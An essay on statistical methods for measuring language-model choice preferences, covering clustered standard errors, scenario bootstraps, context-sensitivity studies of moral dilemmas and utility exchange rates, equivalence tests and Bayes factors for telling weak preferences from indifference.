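Take a single question form and a single context first. A researcher asks a model about 40 dilemmas, 60 times each. The choice probabilities average 50% and have a standard deviation of 0.15 between dilemmas. Treating the 2,400 answers as independent draws from one choice probability gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/2400}=0.010$. If the dilemmas are a sample of a larger set, the correct figure is

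$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{40}+\frac{0.2275}{2400}}=0.026$$

The 0.2275 is $0.25-0.15^2$, which is below 0.25 because $p(1-p)$ is smaller in dilemmas where the model has a preference. The 95% interval is about ±5 percentage points instead of ±2. Ten times as many answers would lower the standard error only to 0.024, and it would stay there even with unlimited answers.

The table compares three designs for different amounts of variation between scenarios. The average is 50% throughout.

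| Scenario standard deviation | 40 scenarios, 60 answers each | 40 scenarios, 600 answers each | 400 scenarios, 6 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.15 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 0.30 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| 0.45 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.023 |

The last design uses no more answers than the first, but halves the standard error when the scenario standard deviation is 0.15. The simple formula would be exactly right if every answer came from a new scenario, but good scenarios take work to write. If writing one scenario takes $k$ times as much work as collecting one answer, the best number of answers per scenario is $\sqrt{k\,\overline{p(1-p)}/\sigma_s^2}$. In the example, this is about 32 when $k = 100$.

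A standard deviation of 0.45 corresponds to a model that picks one option 95% of the time in half of the dilemmas and 5% in the other half. Such a model produces little sampling noise, but its average is the least certain in the table.

Detecting a weak average preference therefore takes many scenarios. If choice probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15 across scenarios, a study needs about 440 scenarios for 80% power to detect an average of 52%, even if it measures every choice probability exactly. With 40 scenarios, the power is about 13%.

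Opposite preferences in different dilemmas can also cancel out, leaving an average near 50%. If the choice probabilities in the example follow a normal distribution, about three quarters of them are more than 5 percentage points from 50%. The researcher can check for this by comparing the spread of the observed shares with the spread expected from sampling noise alone. With 60 answers per dilemma, the shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.065 if the model were indifferent in every dilemma, and 0.162 in the example.

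### Fixed and random scenarios

The standard error of 0.026 applies only if the researcher treats the 40 dilemmas as a sample of similar ones. If the researcher wants the average over exactly these 40, the differences between them add no uncertainty. The standard error is then 0.010, which reflects only the noise from sampling the model's outputs.

Statisticians call scenarios *fixed* if the conclusion covers only them, and *random* if they represent a larger set. A company that checks whether an update changed its model's answers to a standard list of prompts can treat the list as fixed. A researcher who claims that a model tends to break moral rules must treat the scenarios as random, because the claim extends beyond the 40 dilemmas in the study. Miller treats evaluation questions in general as a sample from an unseen "super-population".

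Researchers rarely draw dilemmas at random from a larger set. The standard error of 0.026 describes how much the average would vary if the same people wrote another 40 dilemmas by the same method. The average could vary more if other people wrote them.

Researchers face the same choice for question forms and contexts, but they have far fewer examples of each. Suppose the 60 answers per dilemma come from three question forms, all in one context, and the preference varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 across forms and 0.05 across contexts.

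| Source | Standard error from this source alone | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios | 0.024 | 14% |
| 3 question forms | 0.029 | 21% |
| 1 deployment context | 0.050 | 63% |
| 2,400 answers | 0.010 | 2% |
| Total | 0.063 | 100% |

The total gives an interval of ±12 points, but the researcher could not calculate it from this study. The study used one context, which provides no information about differences between contexts, and three forms, which provide very little about differences between forms. An interval based on three values must extend 4.3 standard errors on each side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. With so few forms or contexts, showing a separate result for each one and limiting the conclusion to those tested is more informative.

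### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

A *clustered standard error* allows answers to the same scenario to resemble each other. If $X_{ij}$ is answer $i$ to scenario $j$, coded as 0 or 1, $\bar X$ is the overall average and $n$ is the total number of answers, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_j\Big(\sum_i (X_{ij}-\bar X)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them. Positive and negative deviations largely cancel if the model has no particular tendency in that scenario, but add up if it nearly always picks the same option. When every scenario has the same number of answers, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 40 scenario averages divided by $\sqrt{40}$. In the example this is $0.162/6.32=0.026$, so the 2,400 answers give about as much precision as 380 independent ones.

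The researcher still has to decide what counts as a cluster. In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomization. When several reading questions share a text passage, for example, the passage is the cluster. If a researcher picks ten moral rules and writes four dilemmas about each, the rule is the cluster, and the study has ten clusters instead of 40.

Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples applies here to the number of scenarios, so a study with 2,400 answers to 40 scenarios counts as small. For a 95% interval, using the $t$ distribution raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.02 with 40 scenarios and to 2.26 with ten.

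The *bootstrap over scenarios* gives a similar result without a formula. The researcher draws 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, keeps all the answers to each one, and calculates the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. It tends to be too narrow, by about 4% with 40 scenarios and 18% with ten. Resampling the answers as well would count the sampling noise twice, because the scenario averages already contain it.

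A bootstrap that keeps all the scenarios and resamples only the answers treats the scenarios as fixed. In the example, it would give a standard error of 0.010. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a Substack post, quotes the label "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" from some of Anthropic's benchmark charts. The label appears to describe this kind of bootstrap. The post criticizes it for not specifying whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval.

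### Changing the facts of a moral dilemma

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* measures how much a model's choices change when the facts or emphasis of a dilemma change. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill a gang leader. A consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent further deaths and crimes, an emotional one adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a relational one makes the hostages "your family". These variations keep the actions the same but change the scenario, unlike a deployment context, which changes the task around it.

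The researchers used 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios and made 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations. They gave them to 22 models and collected 60 answers per scenario, following the design of the original survey. For each variation they calculated

$$\text{shift}=p(\text{variation})-p(\text{base scenario})$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing the action that breaks a moral rule. Comparing each dilemma with its own variation cancels the differences between dilemmas, so only differences between the shifts contribute to the uncertainty.

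Nearly all models became more willing to break the rule. Most average shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15, and most of their 95% intervals excluded zero. For a single dilemma near an even split, the shift has a sampling error of about ±0.18, so a shift of this size would usually go undetected. Averaging over many dilemmas is much more precise. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15 between dilemmas, the standard error of the average is about 0.011 for the 269 consequentialist variations and 0.015 for the 138 emotional ones.

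The intervals come from a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. Using that many resamples makes the limits of the intervals more stable but adds no information about the models. The description of the metrics doesn't specify whether the bootstrap resamples dilemmas or answers. Only resampling dilemmas would support a claim about moral dilemmas in general.

Even then, the average depends on the mix of variations. Of the 178 relational variations, 49 concern killing and only three concern breaking promises. The study also has no control for morally irrelevant changes, as the researchers acknowledge. The consequentialist and emotional variations are 10 to 12 words longer than the base scenarios, and adding a neutral sentence of that length would show whether extra text alone shifts the choices. The relational variations are barely longer, so the concern about length doesn't apply to them.

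The study also counts how often a variation moves a dilemma across the 50% line. This *flip rate* is hard to interpret near an even split. If a model picks each action exactly half the time in both versions, two sets of 60 answers will have opposite majorities in about 40% of cases. The study therefore calculates the share of dilemmas close to 50%, since a high share suggests that some flips reflect an unstable baseline.

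Most of the models were fairly decisive. In 19 of 22, the median probability of breaking the rule was below 50%, and for most developers it was lower in newer models, often under 25%. Scherrer and colleagues had found much more uncertainty in 2023, but the comparison is not direct because the newer study kept only dilemmas in which exactly one action breaks a rule and reworded some of them. The comparison between older and newer models doesn't have this problem, since all 22 answered the same dilemmas. As models become more decisive, the choice of scenarios matters more relative to the number of answers sampled.

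The shifts were about equally large in models that usually followed the rules and those that followed them less often. This comparison depends on the scale. Rises from 10% to 20% and from 50% to 60% are both 10 percentage points, but the first is twice as large in log-odds.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People reacted most to the relational variations, with a shift of 0.122, while most models reacted most to the consequentialist ones. To test the human shifts, the researchers used a *mixed-effects model*, which treats scenarios and participants as random:

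$$\text{log-odds}(\text{person } j \text{ breaks the rule in scenario } i)=\beta_0+\beta_v+u_j+q_i$$

Here $\beta_v$ is the effect of the variation, $u_j$ the general tendency of person $j$, and $q_i$ that of dilemma $i$. The model allows rule-breaking to be more common in some dilemmas than in others, but it assumes that a variation has the same effect in every dilemma. If the effects differ, the interval for $\beta_v$ is probably too narrow for conclusions about new dilemmas.

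Comparisons between the human and model shifts are even less certain. The study lists 18 correlations for six models across the 20 dilemmas. With 20 data points, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 18 do.

### Deployment contexts, rewording and temperature

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* instead varies the writing task that surrounds a choice. It collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question appeared in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, and a neutral version with no writing task. A line before the options named the task, and a line after them told the model to carry it out. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

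In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were objective. Each model compared all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in both orders. A Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test was used to check whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts for each trait. This test compares the two contexts within each pair of countries and then combines the 105 comparisons, so a general preference for one country can't be mistaken for an effect of context.

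Across all models, 37% of 300 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded instructions and at different temperatures to see whether smaller changes have similar effects.

| Llama-3.3-70B | Context | Rewording | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant comparisons | 22 of 60 (37%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 150 (5%) |
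| Country–trait combinations whose rank changed significantly | 68 of 90 | 31 of 90 | at most 2 of 90 |
| Average movement in rank, out of 15 places | 1.03 (subjective traits) | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.54 |

At the 5% level, chance alone makes about 5% of comparisons significant, so the first row shows no sign of a temperature effect. The rank changes in the second row, which include a correction for multiple tests, show that rewording has some effect. The number of significant comparisons for rewording is less clear evidence, because chance would produce three or more out of 30 about 19% of the time.

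The rewording also only replaced words with near synonyms, for example "producing" a news article, and the researchers tried just one alternative for each context. Spelling out who dies had a much larger effect in the rerun of the GPT-4o exchange rates. The 10% is therefore evidence about synonyms, and other changes that a researcher considers equivalent could matter more.

With enough answers, even tiny differences become significant, so the percentages don't measure how large the differences are. The 37% and 10% are comparable only because both tests used the same number of answers. The number of significant results also varies between runs. The same comparison of contexts gave 25 to 31 significant results out of 60 at four other temperatures and 31 with the new wording, so the published 22 is the lowest of the six counts.

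Two features of the test especially affect weak preferences. It uses only decisions in which the model picked the same country in both orders, about 80% of the total. If a model prefers a country 52% of the time regardless of order, only half of its decisions pass this filter, and the country wins 54% of those. A 60% preference becomes 69%. The filter therefore exaggerates preferences, and it removes the most answers when preferences are weakest. The test can also miss differences when a context shifts choices towards the first country in some pairs and the second in others, because these shifts partly cancel, and which country counts as first is arbitrary. The true share of differences may be higher than 37%.

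### Separating context from wording

Another result allows a direct comparison of two variance components. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the seven Global North countries from that of the eight Global South countries. A positive gap means the model ranks the North higher, and the maximum is 7.5. Llama-3.3-70B had these gaps on the subjective traits:

| Context | Original wording | Reworded |
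|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The two values in each row differ because of wording and sampling noise. Half the squared difference, averaged over the rows, gives a variance of 0.020, or a standard deviation of 0.14 places. The row averages have a variance of 0.54. Subtracting the part due to wording and noise leaves a standard deviation between contexts of 0.73 places, about five times the 0.14 from wording and noise.

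Most of the variation between contexts comes from the vlog script. Without it, the standard deviation between contexts falls to 0.23, compared with 0.11 for wording and noise. For this model and measure, the main finding is that vlog scripts differ from the other four contexts. All five models, not only Llama, leaned more toward the South in vlog scripts than in their other contexts on average. They leaned more toward the North in the neutral version, so a study using only neutral prompts would overstate how strongly these models favour the North in other contexts.

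Treating the five contexts as a random sample of writing tasks gives an average gap of 2.1 with the original wording, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 3.1. This interval is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the contexts to differ from one another. It still shows that five contexts can establish little about a model's general tendency, however many answers each one has.

Context effects don't depend on the models reasoning first. When Llama-3.3-70B had to answer immediately, 41 of 60 comparisons were significant, compared with 22 when it reasoned first. The researchers think reasoning adds more noise than differences between contexts. Without reasoning, the model was also more consistent between the two answer orders, which makes differences easier to detect.

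### Utilities and exchange rates across contexts

The second experiment repeats part of the work by Mazeika and colleagues. It uses 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths averted in seven world regions, animals saved, more power for AI systems, and nuclear war. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in both orders and in all five contexts. The researchers fitted a separate set of Thurstone utilities for each context.

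The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, mostly because some outcomes are so far apart that no writing task would reverse them. But about 61% of individual outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, most often those about animals and human lives and least often those about world events. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other contexts.

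The study calculates exchange rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues. It sets the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divides the utility of one outcome by that of another, ignoring the signs. For each pair of outcomes, it then divides the largest of the five rates by the smallest. The table shows this factor at the median and at three higher percentiles.

| Model | Median | 75th | 90th | 95th |
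|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.69 | 5.40 | 20.75 | 29.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.15 | 3.09 | 5.40 | 10.06 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.33 | 4.07 | 21.64 | 45.70 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 10.90 | 36.73 | 155.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 7.74 | 25.41 | 75.76 |
| Published average | 2.47 | 5.45 | 22.07 | 38.43 |

The median of 2.47 is unlikely to be mainly sampling noise. Each outcome appears in 980 answers per context, so its utility has a standard error of at least 0.06 relative to "no change", in units of the noise in Thurstone's model. For two outcomes with utilities around 1, noise of that size would produce a factor of roughly 1.2. Running the same context five times would give a firmer baseline, but the tests of rewording and temperature cover only the country rankings.

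Reasoning seems to contribute a good deal. When Qwen answered without it, the median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36. The model may take more account of the context when it reasons, or different reasoning texts may make the utilities noisier.

### Near-zero utilities in the tail

The factors in the tail are much less trustworthy, because dividing by a utility near zero gives a very large ratio. There is no mention of screening for small utilities in the description of the calculation, including the appendix. An outcome such as receiving or owing $1 could easily have a utility close to that of "no change". If its utility is 0.5 in one context and 0.05 in another, every exchange rate involving it changes tenfold, although the utility has changed by only 0.45.

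Sampling noise alone can produce large ratios between an outcome's estimates in different contexts. If an outcome is truly worth the same as "no change" in all five contexts, the largest of its five estimates will typically be about nine times the smallest in absolute value. In about a quarter of cases, the ratio will exceed 22, the published average at the 90th percentile.

A few near-zero outcomes would be enough to fill the tail. Excluding "no change", there are 49 outcomes and 1,176 pairs, and each outcome is in 48 of them, or about 4%. Two near-zero outcomes therefore affect 8% of the pairs, and three affect 12%, so the factor at the 95th percentile could depend on only two outcomes. Pairs that share an outcome are clustered, like answers to the same scenario, so the tail contains far fewer independent observations than pairs.

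The median is much harder to explain this way, because about 15 of the 49 outcomes would need near-zero utilities to affect half of the pairs. The study also calculated rates with $1 million or $100 million as the denominator, whose utilities are probably far from zero for most models. With these denominators, the average factor was 1.92 and 2.09, not much below 2.47. Near-zero utilities may therefore account for much of the tail, but they explain little of the typical shift.

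The zero point can also make the rate vary, because it is set by "no change", an outcome whose value may depend on the context. Suppose outcomes A and B have utilities of 2.0 and 0.5, so the rate is 4. If the value of "no change" is 0.4 higher in another context, the utilities become 1.6 and 0.1, and the rate is 16. If it is 0.4 lower, they become 2.4 and 0.9, and the rate is 2.7. The largest rate is six times the smallest, although the difference between A and B stays at 1.5. The researchers report that Mistral had a strong preference against "no change" in Reddit posts, and Mistral also has the most extreme tail.

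The fitted utilities are public, so other researchers can test this explanation. They could leave out every outcome whose utility is within two standard errors of zero in any context and recalculate the percentiles. If the 95th percentile fell from 38 to single digits while the median stayed near 2, near-zero utilities would explain most of the tail. Comparing differences between utilities, such as the 1.5 between A and B, would avoid both the division and the dependence on "no change".

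## Telling a weak preference from none

Even with the right standard error, an estimate near 50% may reflect a weak preference or none. If a model picks the broken promise in 52 of 100 answers, an ordinary significance test shows no significant difference from 50%. With so few answers, the test would usually give a nonsignificant result even if the true rate were 55%, so the result is not evidence that the model is indifferent.

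Researchers who study people have for decades made the mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. If a non-significant result counted as indifference, anyone could make a model look impartial by asking it fewer questions.

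A large sample can lead to the opposite mistake, assuming that a detectable preference is an important one. If the model picks the broken promise 5,200 times in 10,000, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven in only about one experiment in 15,000. The model almost certainly has a preference on this prompt, but it picks the broken promise only four more times per 100 answers than the other option. Whether that matters depends on the use. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists 52 biases in language models, with effects between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points and a median of 3.1. A three-point effect would be impossible to notice in a single conversation but would change 3,000 outcomes over 100,000 decisions.

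### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that the model has a preference large enough to matter and then tries to rule it out. The researcher must choose in advance an *indifference margin* $\delta$, the largest departure from a choice probability of 50% that will count as no preference. With a margin of 0.05, any choice probability between 45% and 55% counts as indifference.

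The standard procedure, known as *TOST* for "two one-sided tests", compares the observed share with each end of that range:

$$z_L=\frac{\hat p-(0.5-\delta)}{\text{SE}},\qquad z_U=\frac{(0.5+\delta)-\hat p}{\text{SE}}$$

If both values exceed 1.645, the data rule out a preference beyond the margin in either direction. Each test has a 5% error rate, and the combined rate is no higher because the true choice probability can't be both below 45% and above 55%.

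Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The ordinary test against 50% uses the 95% interval, so a study needs to report both intervals. The last column of the table gives the smallest margin at which each count would pass both tests.

| Picks | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from 50%? | Equivalent within ±0.05? | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
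| 52 of 100 | 0.423 to 0.615 | 0.438 to 0.601 | not shown | not shown | 0.101 |
| 520 of 1,000 | 0.489 to 0.551 | 0.494 to 0.546 | not shown | yes | 0.046 |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 0.510 to 0.530 | 0.512 to 0.528 | yes | yes | 0.028 |

The observed share is the same in every row. With 100 answers the result is undecided, with 1,000 it is equivalent to indifference, and with 10,000 it is both significantly different from indifference and equivalent to it. Both can hold in the last row because the model has a preference, but one small enough that the researcher had agreed to ignore it.

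In a fourth possible outcome, the data show that the model has a preference but not whether it is larger than the margin. For example, if the model picks the broken promise 560 times in 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.529 to 0.591. To claim that the preference is larger, the researcher needs what *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls a minimum-effect test. The whole interval must lie outside the margin, as it does for 600 picks in 1,000 (0.569 to 0.630).

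A small sample can't pass an equivalence test with a narrow margin. Even if the answers split 50 to 50, a study needs about 270 of them to pass at ±0.05. With 60 answers per dilemma, the MoralChoice survey could establish indifference only to within ±0.10. With 20 answers per pair, Mazeika and colleagues could establish it only to within ±0.17. For an 80% chance of passing at ±0.05, a study needs about 860 answers if the true choice probability is 50%, and about 1,700 if it is 52%, which is closer to the 55% limit.

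These tests still seem to be rare in research on model values. The closest example concerns decisions that follow explicit rules. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models decide grade appeals, loan applications and emergency priorities. Each prompt contained either an emotional story that the rules said to disregard or a neutral passage of about the same length. Across all models, the story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.4. The whole interval lies within their margin of ±3 points, so they could conclude that the stories made practically no difference on average.

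Results for the individual models were less uniform. For Mistral-7B the change was −2.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to −0.5, so it differs from zero and could exceed the margin. Chun and Elkins caution that this model failed to answer more often in the neutral condition, which may have distorted the result. A caption in the paper treats intervals that merely overlap the margin as proof of a negligible effect. This is wrong because such an interval can also include effects larger than the margin, as Mistral's does. An interval from −50 to 50 would overlap the margin too. In a separate set of immigration cases, the stories raised approvals by 0.8 points, a change that was statistically detectable but inside the margin, like the last row of the table.

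*TextSeal* (2026), a paper on hidden watermarks in model-written text, applies the method to a preference near 50%. Human readers compared watermarked and ordinary text in five languages, and the share who preferred the watermarked version did not differ significantly from one half in any of them. The researchers didn't take this as proof that readers can't tell the difference, so they also ran an equivalence test with a margin of ±5%.

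### Where the margin comes from

The margin can decide the result, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the data can nearly always get the answer they want. According to *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), researchers should base the margin on the intended use and set it in advance, in the units of the quantity being tested.

The margin for a choice probability can be set by counting decisions. Suppose a company uses a model to settle 10,000 near ties a year between applicants from two groups. At a choice probability of 55%, one group wins 5,500 times and the other 4,500. If the company can accept a gap of 1,000, it can use a margin of ±0.05. If it can accept a gap of only 100, it needs a margin of ±0.005 and about 86,000 answers for an 80% chance of passing. No margin on the choice probability is safe if the company runs the model at temperature 0 and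 the first token settles the answer.

Medical researchers can sometimes find the smallest difference that matters by asking patients how they feel. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a 100 mm scale for back pain on which this difference is 9 mm, because at that point patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". Nobody feels a change in a model's choice probability, so for models researchers have to base the threshold on the consequences of the decisions.

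Chun and Elkins justify their ±3 points by what institutions tolerate. They cite a threshold of 4 to 5 points for differences in loan approvals, about 5% disagreement between nurses in emergency triage, and bands of 2 to 3% for rounding grades. This is the right kind of argument. The triage figure fits less well than the others because disagreement between nurses can go either way and may average out over patients, whereas a shift in a model's choices always favours the same side.

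Other studies base the margin on how models behave. *Relative Bias* (2025) derives it from how much a set of baseline models differ from one another. That works for finding unusual models, but if every baseline model favours younger patients, a model that does the same will pass. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses ±5 points to test whether eight similar models are equivalent, partly because the gap to another group of models was 30 to 48 points. A difference can be small next to that gap and still be important. The paper also repeats its test at ±3 and ±7 points, which is good practice because the outcome can depend on the margin. In the table above, a result of 520 out of 1,000 would pass at ±0.07 and fail at ±0.03.

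As a fallback, Lakens suggests that researchers with no theory or practical threshold use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This makes sense when each participant takes money and time to recruit. Sampled answers are so cheap that, under the same rule, a student would use a margin of ±0.05 and a laboratory ±0.005 for the same model and question. Lakens stresses that a margin chosen this way doesn't show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone.

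If the study cannot justify a margin, it can report the smallest margin that would pass, as in the last column of the table. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from claims of equivalence. With 52 picks in 100, the data exclude preferences of about 10 points or more, and readers can judge whether that is good enough for their purpose.

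The margin's units matter as well. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) found a difference of −0.125 on a five-point scale, with a 90% interval from −0.3006 to 0.0506, which extends 0.0006 beyond the equivalence margin of ±0.3. The researchers did not claim equivalence, and they would have had little basis for doing so even if the interval had fallen within the margin, because they took the 0.3 from a plan that measured effects in standard deviations. In a study of model preferences, a margin of ±0.05 in choice probability corresponds to ±0.20 in log-odds and ±0.13 on Thurstone's scale, so a margin of ±0.05 on either of those scales would be much stricter.

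### The probability of near-indifference

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the preference is negligible. The researcher combines the prior with the data, then adds up the posterior probability between 45% and 55%. Bayesian statisticians call this range the *region of practical equivalence*, or ROPE. With a uniform prior, the probability that the model's true rate is in this range is 65% for 52 picks in 100, 97% for 520 in 1,000, and almost 100% for 5,200 in 10,000.

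Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*, turns the region into a decision rule using the 95% *highest density interval*, the range that contains 95% of the probability and in which every value is more plausible than any value outside. The researcher accepts indifference for practical purposes if the interval lies entirely inside the region, rejects indifference if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise leaves the decision open.

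In a blog post, Lakens (2017) calls this procedure a much more logical comparison for equivalence tests. The two methods usually agree, but they disagree for 520 picks in 1,000. The 95% highest density interval runs from 0.489 to 0.551, just past the edge of the region, so Kruschke's rule reaches no decision, while the equivalence test finds equivalence. The disagreement comes from using a 95% interval instead of a 90% one and has little to do with the philosophy behind either method.

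The prior also affects this probability somewhat. A uniform prior gives the region between 45% and 55% only a 10% probability before any data, so 65% is a large increase. A researcher who expects most hard dilemmas to be near ties would start and end with a higher probability. A prior that allows only values within the region makes the probability 100% before the first answer.

### Bayes factors

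A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. One hypothesis here is exact indifference, a choice probability of one half. The other is that the model has some preference, with a prior that describes how strong it might be. If that prior is uniform, all counts from 0 to $n$ are equally probable, so each has a probability of $1/(n+1)$. The Bayes factor in favour of indifference is then

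$$\text{BF}_{01}=\frac{\binom{n}{x}\,0.5^n}{1/(n+1)}=(n+1)\binom{n}{x}0.5^n$$

If the model is exactly indifferent, the probability of 52 picks in 100 is 7.35%. Under a uniform prior on the pick rate, it is 0.99%. The data therefore favour indifference by about 7.4 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of indifference is now 88%.

This is surprisingly strong support for indifference, given that an equivalence test leaves the same data undecided. The uniform prior puts half of its probability on choice probabilities below 25% or above 75%, which make 52 picks extremely unlikely. Indifference is favored mainly because it predicts the data better than these strong preferences do. The comparison changes considerably if the alternative is a weak preference.

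| Prior for "some preference" | 52 of 100 | 520 of 1,000 | 5,200 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 7 to 1 for indifference | 11 to 1 for | 37 to 1 against |
| Uniform from 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.6 to 1 for | 2.3 to 1 for | 190 to 1 against |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.1 to 1 for | 1.2 to 1 for | 370 to 1 against |

With a prior between 45% and 55%, the 7 to 1 ratio falls to nearly 1 to 1. Even 1,000 answers barely distinguish exact indifference from a preference of unknown size in that range.

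One objection is that the result depends heavily on the prior. Chun and Elkins report a Bayes factor of 18.7 for no effect of emotional stories, based on a prior that they fitted to the sizes of framing effects in people. When they varied the width of the prior tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, the Bayes factor also varied tenfold, ranging from 6.2 to 62.5. Another common approximation gave 120. All of these values favour no effect, but any one of them alone reflects the choice of prior as well as the data.

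Defenders of Bayes factors can reply that the prior is part of the hypothesis. "This model could have any preference at all" and "this model has at most a weak preference" are different claims, so the evidence against them can reasonably differ. On this view, researchers should choose the prior that matches their question. The narrow prior suits a researcher trying to tell a weak preference from none, and its result of 1.1 to 1 fairly describes what 100 answers can show. The uniform prior would suit a researcher who wants to know whether the model has a strong preference or none.

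I find the reply convincing only if the researcher fixes the prior in advance, as with the margin, and also shows the result under a few other priors. With 10,000 answers the choice of prior matters less, since the result favours a preference under all three priors in the table.

With large samples, a significance test and a Bayes factor can support opposite conclusions. If the model picks the broken promise 5,098 times in 10,000, the result is right at the edge of significance at the 5% level, yet the Bayes factor with a uniform prior favours exact indifference by about 12 to 1. Statisticians call this conflict Lindley's paradox. It arises because the count is improbable under exact indifference but even less probable under a prior spread over every possible preference. The margin is used to judge whether a preference of one percentage point matters, since neither result shows this.

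### Whether a model can be exactly indifferent

The Bayes factors above assume that a choice probability of exactly one half is plausible. This assumption is hard to defend for a single prompt, because the two answer tokens almost never have equal scores.

Rounding can produce exact ties. Ferrara, whose study appears below, ran some models in bfloat16, a number format with only about three significant digits. If the software also rounds the final scores to this format, scores between 16 and 32 come in steps of 0.125. Two tokens can then tie at 50%, and the next possible choice probability is 53.1%. Such a tie depends on the number format and could disappear on other hardware, so it is a poor definition of indifference.

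Exact indifference makes more sense as a crossing point. GPT-4o switched from the car to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, so if its choice probability changes smoothly with the amount, some amount in between must give exactly 50%. The test of rational choice in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes a continuity axiom that requires such a point. However, a prompt has to state the amount in digits, and the exact crossing point will almost always fall between two amounts that a researcher could print, so its existence doesn't make it likely that any given pair of options lies on it.

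A pair of options with identical text has an order-balanced average of exactly 50%, because swapping them changes nothing and any position effect cancels. Researchers can include such pairs to check their software, but a result of 50% is not evidence about the model's values.

The point hypothesis can still be a useful approximation. If the true choice probability is 50.1%, treating the model as exactly indifferent does no harm in a study with 100 answers. With 10,000 answers, the most likely count is about 5,010, and the Bayes factor with a uniform prior favours exact indifference by 78 to 1, although the hypothesis is false. The expected count starts to favour a preference only at about 3.7 million answers. Beyond that, the evidence against exact indifference grows without limit, though the hypothesis was implausible before any data were collected.

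A better hypothesis is that the choice probability lies inside the margin. It is also possible to calculate a Bayes factor for this, and Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, establish a formal connection between the two approaches. The Bayes factor is the odds of being inside the region after the data, divided by the odds before:

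$$\text{BF}_{\text{region}}=\frac{P(\text{inside}\mid\text{data})/P(\text{outside}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{inside})/P(\text{outside})}$$

If a model picks an option 52 times in 100, then under a uniform prior the odds that its true rate lies between 45% and 55% rise from 1:9 to about 13:7, a Bayes factor of 17. With 5,200 picks in 10,000, the Bayes factor for that region is in the billions, but the Bayes factor against exact indifference is 37. A study that reports a Bayes factor "for indifference" therefore has to specify whether it means the region or a rate of exactly 50%.

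In real results, an exact 50% often has a more mundane explanation than indifference. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of language models and asked them whether anything had changed. The score is the probability that an altered run gets a stronger "yes" than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 0.500 because it gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647. An equivalence test on the answers alone would have shown perfect indifference with a zero-width interval, just as it would for a model that always answers "A".

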